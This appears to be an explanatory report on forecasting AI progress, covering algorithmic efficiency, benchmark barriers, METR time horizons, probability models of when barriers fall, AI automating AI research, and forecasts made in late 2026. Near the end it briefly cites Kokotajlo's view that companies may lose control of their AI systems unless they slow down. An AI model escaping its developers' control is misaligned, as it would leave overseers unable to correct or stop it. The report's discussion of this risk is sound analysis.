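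Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared designs at different sizes. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises how the transformer's advantage grew, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations to 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. By 2023 the advantage reaches 352-fold, even for transformers trained on too little data, as Kaplan's 2020 advice recommended. Chinchilla's correction of that advice adds a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements add 2.6:

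352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total gain. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore have come from running these two ideas on ever larger computers. It makes little sense to credit such a gain to compute or method alone, because the transformer was only a few times better than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, and an LSTM with a 2023 compute budget would have wasted most of it.

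The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no yearly efficiency gain when compared with ordinary transformers, but appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM.

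These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large transformers. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small when a company compares its methods with those of the year before. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to do what would have taken 10²⁶ with last year's methods, which makes the new methods about 3.3 times as efficient. If compute were held at last year's 10²⁵ operations, they would still be 2.5 times as efficient. If real figures are similar, most of a year's measured progress would remain without any increase in compute. Davidson asks companies to publish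 the numbers needed to settle this.

The growth of compute also hides some invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever faster chips busy takes a lot of new engineering. If a company trains a larger model while its chips run at the same fraction of their top speed as last year, it appears to have added only compute, even if maintaining that fraction took new engineering.

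A method's failure to overcome a barrier in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence against the method, as with written working in mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of compute could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, because researchers may not recognise a good idea until they try it at large scale.

### The slowdown reports of 2024 and what followed

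In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that larger training runs were disappointing the leading laboratories. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI released it three months later as GPT-4.5.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That November, Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

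OpenAI's figures, published in November 2026, support the reports about text prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after the main run.

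Yet the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The 2024 reports seem to have been accurate, but it was wrong to take them as a forecast of slower progress.

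The timing at different companies also suggests that a new method was responsible. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One would expect this if the two companies adopted large-scale training in reasoning at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research, and the two explanations are compatible.

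Text prediction then began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how 13 OpenAI models performed on code kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 14% a year instead of 2%.

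The figures do not show how much of the change came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not sped up as much. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of text was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

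Sutskever's emphasis on research fits Kaplan's account of where the gains came from. But he spoke only about three months before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, so his remarks were a poor guide to how soon text prediction would improve. The AAAI result is harder to judge because OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model only six months earlier, and people could reasonably disagree about whether reinforcement learning on that scale was a "current approach" or a new one. Someone who counted it as new could have agreed with the majority and still expected rapid progress.

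### Which barriers people remember

People mostly remember the barriers that someone turned into a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and scoring method that a research community adopts to represent some wider ability. A good benchmark also helps developers remove the barrier it measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model to track its performance.

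Every barrier in the table for which a computer can score attempts within hours or days fell in about five years or less, except chess and Go, which had to wait for faster machines. Other abilities take longer to test. Demonstrating that a driverless car is safe takes hundreds of millions of miles, and a fair test of learning on the job would take months. An ability that nobody knows how to score, such as taste in mathematical questions, could remain out of reach for decades without appearing in a list of benchmarks. A forecaster who looks only at benchmarks will therefore underestimate how long the remaining barriers will last.

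But lists of barriers also understate what scale has done, because they leave out abilities that models gained before anyone had declared them impossible. GPT-3, for example, learned to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and few people had said beforehand that a text predictor could not do this.

The way researchers choose questions can also make progress look faster than it is. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from almost 1,000 contributors. The benchmark's makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The best score in the benchmark's paper, from early 2025, was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

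Some of the first gains on such a test may be luck. If a model would answer a certain question correctly half the time, it has an even chance of failing the one attempt that decides whether the question stays in the test. If it fails and the question stays, it still has an even chance of answering correctly next time, without having improved. This effect is far too small to explain a rise to 74%, but it makes a starting score near zero look more like a barrier than it is.

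A model can also pass a benchmark without having the full ability, because a high score on single tries can hide unreliability. Small errors add up over repeated tries, as they do in long sums. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will give five correct answers in a row only 86% of the time. Testers could look for such gaps with questions that some model has already got wrong, but the results would not show how common the gaps are in ordinary use.

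Most of the table's dates mark a first success, and a stricter standard would change some of them. If a program had to play soundly against every strategy an amateur can handle, the Go barrier would still stand ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

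## What to expect if a barrier takes years, and if it takes decades

Forecasters use the record of past barriers in two ways. Some measure how fast AI systems have improved overall and assume that the pace will continue despite any obstacles. Others list the remaining barriers and estimate how long each will last. The first method now points to very capable systems within a few years, while the second can give almost any date, depending on how long the forecaster expects the barriers to last.

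### Extending METR's trend

The trend that forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The team put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of them, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and for most tasks the team used the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each model tried each task about eight times.

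To find a model's horizon, the team fitted the formula

chance of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, σ is the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 10-hour horizon would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes, although Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure such high success rates.

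A model that can do a job half the time is still far from reliable enough for a company to leave it unsupervised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that this gap equaled two doublings of the horizon, or 14 months of progress at the pace of the time.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The table extends both rates from there.

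| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | May 2030 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had expected the one-month mark between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The doubling time is more certain than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Horizons for the best models are even less certain because few tasks are long enough to test them. When METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in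 early 2026, the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

That estimate also led Ajeya Cotra to change her mind, perhaps too soon. In January, she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her original figure, though METR had changed the tasks in between.

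### What the extrapolation assumes

The trend since 2019 already reflects several barriers that developers overcame. Reasoning models, for example, arrived partway through and steepened it. Extending the trend therefore assumes that developers will overcome future barriers as quickly as past ones, and that longer tasks won't need an ability much harder to produce than earlier ones.

Learning on the job could be such an ability. A newcomer can do a one-hour task with almost no memory of earlier work, but a year-long project depends on what the person learned in the first months. Horizons could keep doubling until they reach a few weeks and then stall, with no sign of the stall in today's results.

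The trend may not be a straight line either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on METR's data and other measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, but several accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Two lines suggest that one barrier fell and progress then became steady again, whereas an accelerating curve suggests that progress speeds up further progress. These explanations imply very different dates, and the data are not yet sufficient to distinguish between them.

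Nearly all of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update added some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

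Figures from inside companies are lower than METR's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish real research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With these figures, METR's formula gives a horizon of about two and a half hours in October, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He concludes that the well-known forecasts overestimate what AI can do in real work.

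Part of the gap comes from METR timing people who are new to the task. In an experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's researchers estimate how long a job would take someone who already knows the code, that alone could explain a tenfold difference.

The rate of growth looks more like METR's. By the same formula, OpenAI's internal horizon was about 40 minutes in March, so it doubled roughly every three and a half months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two dates, and researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. But Naam, using the 80% standard, finds much slower growth between June and October than the extrapolations predict. So the level of METR's horizon is a poor guide to what an AI system can do in a company that knows its own work well,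 and the evidence on how fast the horizon grows there is mixed.

### Waiting for one barrier

The other way to forecast is to treat a barrier as something that has a certain chance of falling each year. If that chance never changes, then

chance of falling within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average time that such barriers last.

| Average life | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
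|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 28% | 81% | 96% | over 99% |
| 5 years | 18% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 30 years | 3% | 15% | 28% | 49% |

The median time for a barrier to fall is well below the average, because a few barriers last very long. If the average is five years, half of all barriers fall within three and a half, which was also the median for those that had fallen by late 2026. But most of those were tasks a computer can score. For something like taste in mathematical questions, an average of 30 years may be a better guess than five.

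If a barrier has the same chance of falling each year, its age doesn't affect how much longer it should last. A barrier with an average life of five years that has already stood for ten should still last another five on average. In practice, nobody knows the average in advance, and a long wait is evidence that it is high.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a barrier belongs to a type that lasts 3 years on average or to a type that lasts 30. A barrier of the first type has a 19% chance of surviving five years, and one of the second type an 85% chance. If this one does survive, the probability that it is the slow type rises to

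0.85 / (0.85 + 0.19) ≈ 82%

| Years without success | Chance that the barrier is the slow type | Chance that it falls in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 41% |
| 5 | 82% | 27% |
| 10 | 95% | 18% |

The second row fits learning on the job if the barrier dates from Patel's essay of June 2025. Dating it from the discovery of catastrophic forgetting in 1989 instead almost rules out the fast type and lowers the chance for the next five years to 15%. The estimate depends more on the starting date than on any technical fact about continual learning.

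Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, proposed a more general version in 2021 called semi-informative priors. The method deliberately ignores how close success seems. It uses only broad facts, such as how long people have been trying and how often ambitious research goals succeed. If *f* is the chance of success on the first attempt and *n* attempts have failed, then

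chance on the next attempt = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

If *f* is 1 in 300 a year for artificial general intelligence, and the 70 years since AI became a field in 1956 count as failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. Davidson's central estimate was higher, about 8% by 2036, because an attempt can also be a certain increase in research effort or computation, not only a calendar year.

That choice matters a lot when effort is growing fast. If research on a problem grows by half every year, the next five years will see more than six times as much research as all previous years combined. Few people worked on catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and their networks were tiny, so 37 years without a solution is weaker evidence of difficulty than it sounds.

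### Several barriers at once

When a goal requires several barriers to fall, it can be unlikely to be met soon even if each barrier has a fair chance of falling. If there are five independent barriers, each with a 50% chance of falling within five years, the chance that all of them fall in that time is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each barrier's chance of falling stays the same every year, it would take about 15 years for the chance that all five have fallen to reach 50%.

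If each of the five barriers has a 50% chance of being removed, and the same discovery would remove them all, the chance that all five are removed is also 50%. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 30% chance that someone finds a general method that removes all five, and that the possibility of separate solutions brings each barrier's total chance of removal up to 50%. The chance that all five are removed is then just over 30%, almost all of it from the general method. Someone forecasting the whole list should therefore spend most of their effort on working out whether the barriers share a cause.

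A single method, reinforcement learning on checked answers, raised scores in competition mathematics, on the ARC puzzles and in programming within about two years. Driverless cars, by contrast, needed many separate improvements. In Khoja and Hiscott's view, only continual learning still needs a breakthrough.

It also matters whether a goal requires overcoming every barrier. Waymo's cars carry passengers safely without learning to drive the way a teenager does. A forecast that AI will match people at everything depends on when the last barrier is overcome, but a forecast about a particular use may not depend on that barrier at all.

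### If growth in compute slows

The chance per year is unlikely to stay constant. One reason to expect it to fall is that developers can't keep increasing compute at the recent pace. Suppose a large training run cost $1 billion in 2026, the compute used grew 4.5-fold a year, and each dollar bought 40% more compute every year. The cost would then pass $100 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion in 2032, close to 1% of the world's annual output. Chips and electricity would also run short.

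In his 2025 essay on continual learning, Patel argued that each year before about 2030 has a better chance of bringing general intelligence than each year after, because compute cannot keep growing this fast beyond then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) likewise expected progress to slow, leaving aside any help from AI, as training compute and the number of human researchers grow more slowly.

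This produces a forecast that the barrier will fall either soon or much later. Suppose a barrier has an annual rate of falling of 0.15 through 2030 and 0.04 afterwards. It has a 45% chance of falling by the end of 2030. If it is still standing then, the expected further wait is 25 years, and the chance that it falls during the following decade is only 33%, compared with 78% if the rate had stayed at 0.15. The cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2033, but no date in the 2030s is particularly likely.

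A slowdown in compute growth would also hold back new methods, since researchers need compute to find and test them. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers could still devote more of a fixed budget to whatever works best.

### If AI automates AI research

The chance would rise instead if AI systems took over the work of finding new methods, a goal OpenAI has set itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its own later figures make the intern sound less capable, since its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Their estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring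 training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In September, people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Researchers' use of AI at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown very fast. Patel cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI agents most. Their use rose from about $1,000 worth a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are evidence that researchers rely on AI, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

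METR tried to measure that directly in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the main results. Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, 1.9 times as fast. The 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

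Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. METR's involvement makes the finding much more credible than a company's own claim, but the 80% figure is a guess.

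### Experiments as the bottleneck

The main objection to expecting an explosion of progress is that researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need compute. In a ten-day project, a researcher might work for five days and wait another five for experiments to run. If AI makes the researcher's part ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half days. Even an infinitely fast researcher would only halve the time. OpenAI similarly warned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than its figures for code and experiments.

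Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this into account and still finds METR's result alarming. Her argument runs backwards from the doubling:

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Methods depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, tripling progress then takes nine times the labour.
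3. Each new idea is harder to find than the last, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies labour at Anthropic by about ten.

Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12. This agreement lends her estimate some support, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. A lot also depends on the second step. If compute matters more than labour, AI would need to have multiplied labour by more than ten to explain the doubling, and further gains would be harder to get.

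In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. The evidence seems only moderate that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). The doubling shows that extra labour can help without extra compute, but compute could still become the limit a little later, and some new methods might appear only with larger training runs. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

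Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the strength of a feedback loop, which behaves like Turing's chain reaction. The loop dies out if each improvement in AI leads, on average, to less than one further improvement of the same size. Otherwise nothing in the loop itself stops it. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too. One year of faster progress can't show that the loop will stay strong after the easier ideas run out.

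Patel changed his mind because of the same loop. Earlier in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away at most, and that systems as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because developers care whether a method works and can usually measure whether it does. One critic replied that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty. Patel answered that loss on unseen text is already a good general measure, and that others exist.

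Patel also expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so research would run six times as fast. A barrier that would take 30 years on average to overcome at the old pace would then take five, and the chance of overcoming it within five years would rise from 15% to 63%. Patel can therefore believe both that learning on the job is unsolved and that superintelligence is near. The calculation fails for any barrier whose tests take a fixed amount of time, such as a six-month trial in a real job.

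### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's findings moved other forecasts as well. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds in August that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that he and the rest of the group expected this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

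These forecasts move so easily partly because they depend on guesses about how long a horizon is enough. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their date for fully automated programming about a year and a half earlier. They had lowered their estimate of the doubling time, and Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that cut alone moves the date about six months earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed the need to guess the required horizon among the method's "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the measured speed-up of programmers.

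In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published in November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was more sceptical. He accepts that AI could speed up its own development but doubts that a fixed supply of compute would allow many orders of magnitude of improvement. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

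In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts with much later dates. The panel it polled in April and May included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated researchers are worth more to a company than the best human ones | likely in 2027 |
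| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, if this happens by 2100 | median 2047 |
| AI experts on the panel | The same | median 2050 |

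The dates conflict less than they seem to, because they are for different milestones. An AI system could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be a poor video editor. The panel's milestone covers every office occupation, so it isn't reached until AI can do the last of them. But the panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, and they would be later without that assumption.

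A single date also doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks much earlier or later dates are. If the chance per year were constant, a median of 2040 would imply only about a 10% chance before 2029. Erdil gives a more extreme outcome a 20% chance, so his view is closer to "soon or much later" than you would guess from his median.

The panel answered before most of the year's advances, and its members have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This comparison is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it covers a short period of unusually fast progress and provides little evidence about barriers that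 no benchmark measures. Like the heads of AI companies, *AI 2027* overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that measured progress was about 65% as fast as it predicted, and they later raised that figure to 75%.

### Preparing for both

If the important barriers fall within a few years, only measures that are quick to put in place will matter. A government could give outside evaluators access to unreleased models, agree with companies on when to halt a training run, or extend existing unemployment benefits. If the barriers last for decades, there is time to set up new regulators, negotiate treaties that countries can verify, retrain workers, and learn from smaller accidents first.

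The earlier example of a barrier that lasts either 3 or 30 years on average shows how much lead time matters. The table gives the chance that a measure started today would be ready before the barrier falls.

| Time needed | If the average wait is 3 years | If it is 30 years | If both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 97% | 84% |
| 5 years | 19% | 85% | 52% |
| 10 years | 4% | 72% | 38% |

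The average wait in the last column is 16.5 years, but there is a 50% chance that the barrier falls within 5.5 years. A plan timed for the average would be far too late in the fast case and would probably finish too early in the slow one.

If a country expects a barrier to take years and it takes decades, the country may pass clumsy rules, and young people may give up long degrees that would have served them well. A country that expects decades will have almost nothing ready if the barrier takes only years. This second mistake seems far worse to Kokotajlo, because he expects companies to lose control of their systems unless they slow down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Yet they agree that even a 20% chance is large enough to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

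After a barrier falls, the effect on jobs depends on how quickly AI spreads. If it spreads through other work as slowly as driverless cars have, employers and unions may have years to adjust after the first demonstration. But software can spread much faster than cars, and a company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators.

Waiting to see whether a barrier takes years or decades delays preparation and provides little evidence. After three years without success, the chance that the barrier is the slow type has risen only from 50% to 71%, while a five-year measure that starts three years late has a 42% chance of being ready instead of 52%. Direct tests could settle the question sooner, for example by checking whether METR's staff begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful, or whether an AI system improves over six months in a real job.
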